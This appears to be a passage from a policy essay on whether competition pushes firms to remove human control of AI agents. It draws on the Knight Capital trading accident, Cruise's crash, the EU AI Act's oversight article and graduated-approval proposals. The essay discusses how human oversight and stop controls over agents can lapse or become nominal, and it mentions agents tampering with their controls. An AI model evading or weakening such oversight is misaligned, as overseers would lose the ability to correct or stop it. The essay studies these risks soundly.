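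Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but it didn't mark them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The main tool for monitoring risk relied entirely on people and gave no automatic warnings. It also didn't display the limits it was supposed to help enforce, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up soon after the opening but couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

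The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. If these positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second. An automatic limit could have stopped the trading then, long before a person could have understood the problem.

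The rule also required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with it. The SEC found the 2012 certificate defective because it omitted this statement. SEC records show that the agency fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had already cost, in the first case it brought under the rule. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent the error but failed to, and it merged with a competitor within a year of the accident.

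Trading therefore supports part of the competition argument. People stopped controlling individual trades and never resumed. They did regain control over how much the machines may do and when they must stop, which takes much less time and, when it works, stops a runaway program faster than any person could. But the circuit breakers came only after a crash. Exchanges can also enforce a halt because every trade on them passes through their computers. Many AI agents run on private systems that share no such central point, so a regulator would find it harder to stop all of them at once.

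### Why a business might keep people in control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case against this argument. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business. They accept that firms have often competed by neglecting safety, as American steamboat and meatpacking companies once did. In their account, these companies neglected safety because they could leave others to pay for accidents, and stopped when regulation made them pay. In the two-firm example, such regulation raises $\lambda$. Their analysis excludes military AI.

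Self-driving cars give this some support. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, then Waymo's main American rival, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise lost its permit to run driverless cars in California, and in 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding its robotaxis. Waymo, the more cautious company, now leads the market. But customers and investors did not discipline Cruise by themselves. A public authority took away its permit, partly because Cruise had not been open about the accident.

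The San Francisco blackout is a harder case. The stuck cars mostly harmed people outside the company, and Waymo responded by having its cars ask for human confirmation less often, which may well have made the service safer. A firm with a strong interest in avoiding accidents will choose whatever prevents them most cheaply, and that may not be a person. Automated checks on coding agents, for example, catch far more dangerous commands than people do.

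Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that approving each action is only one way for people to control AI. They also count monitoring, audits and fail-safes, and they expect supervising AI to become a larger part of people's jobs. This is a good answer if the aim is to prevent accidents, but a weaker one to Kulveit and colleagues, who worry about who decides what the economy is for. Agents could take those decisions away from people without ever causing an accident, and no customer or insurer would have a reason to object.

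Firms sometimes delay work for the sake of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This doesn't show whether a firm would keep people in control of its agents while rivals let theirs operate without human control.

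### Rules that bind every rival

A rule that applies to everyone removes the advantage of dropping human control, at least for firms that obey it. Hendrycks, who makes the evolutionary argument, also recommends regulation and cites American aviation as a model. US regulators approve new aircraft before they enter service, and deaths on commercial flights fell by 95% over 20 years.

For AI, the most direct rule of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Their makers must design them so that a person can oversee them, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. The overseer must also be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Foreign companies that sell such systems in the EU must comply too, so European firms don't lose their home market to less careful rivals.

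National authorities will enforce the article and can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is a far stronger threat than a fixed $12 million. But the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance before selling them, so an authority may learn of a problem only after something has gone wrong, as the SEC did with Knight.

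The article was originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Under that timetable, it would not constrain any of these firms for another year. The article also leaves out many systems. The Act exempts military ones, and governments have yet to agree on binding rules for weapons. Most coding agents don't count as high-risk.

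Even a firm that follows Article 14 could have human control in name only. It could install a stop button, train its reviewers and authorize them to overrule the system, and they might still approve nearly everything without looking. The article requires that people be able to intervene but sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A regulator could test how many they catch by planting known errors, and a firm that had cut its reviewers' time to a few seconds per case would fail, even if its documents showed compliance.

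Kulveit and colleagues raise the deeper objection that firms which profit from automation will use their wealth to weaken the rules. The postponement shows that a rule can be weakened before it applies to anyone, but it doesn't prove them right, since the Commission also argued that the technical standards firms need were not ready. International rivalry adds to the difficulty. China's national framework for AI safety calls for circuit breakers and "one-click control" of highly autonomous systems, which suggests that the two sides want similar things, but the framework is guidance rather than law.

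### Letting agents earn their autonomy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus comes from a meeting in May where researchers, officials and AI companies discussed AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including some from competing American and Chinese companies. A companion report on agents accepts that people can't approve every action in a long task. It recommends asking for their approval at certain points, depending on how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is, and asking less often as an agent proves reliable.

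This is probably the most realistic answer to the competition argument, because it drops the approvals that cost the most and prevent the least harm. In the two-firm example, a firm that worked this way might recover most of the $10 million in sales and avoid most of the $30 million in harm. The Consensus also treats doubts about reliability as a main obstacle to using agents, which gives developers a commercial reason to build in control that customers can trust.

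The Consensus sets research priorities and the companion report collects good practice, but neither is binding. Until customers write the recommendations into contracts or regulators adopt them, a careless rival faces no penalty for ignoring them.

Graduated approval also resembles the first step in Hendrycks's story, in which people remove checks because nothing has gone wrong for a while. The risk depends largely on how long a clean record an agent needs before people relax the checks. If an agent completes 1,000 actions without a serious error, the 95% confidence limit on its error rate is still about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that it makes a disastrous error less than once in a million actions, it would need a clean record of about 3 million actions. Few firms will wait that long, and the record should restart with each new version of the model, because that version may behave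 differently.

The companion report proposes safeguards that could prevent a gradual, irreversible loss of human control. People should be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any time, using controls the agent can't tamper with, and to undo its actions where possible. The report cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. These users seem to be watching for trouble instead of answering every approval prompt, although we can't tell from the number of interruptions how much trouble they miss.

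Human approval is meaningful only if a firm is also willing to withdraw autonomy it has given an agent. The firm could restore checks whenever the agent makes a serious error, changes to a new model or starts an unfamiliar kind of work. Restoring them slows the firm down again when rivals may be pulling ahead, so a firm acting alone may delay. A rule that also binds its rivals would help most here.
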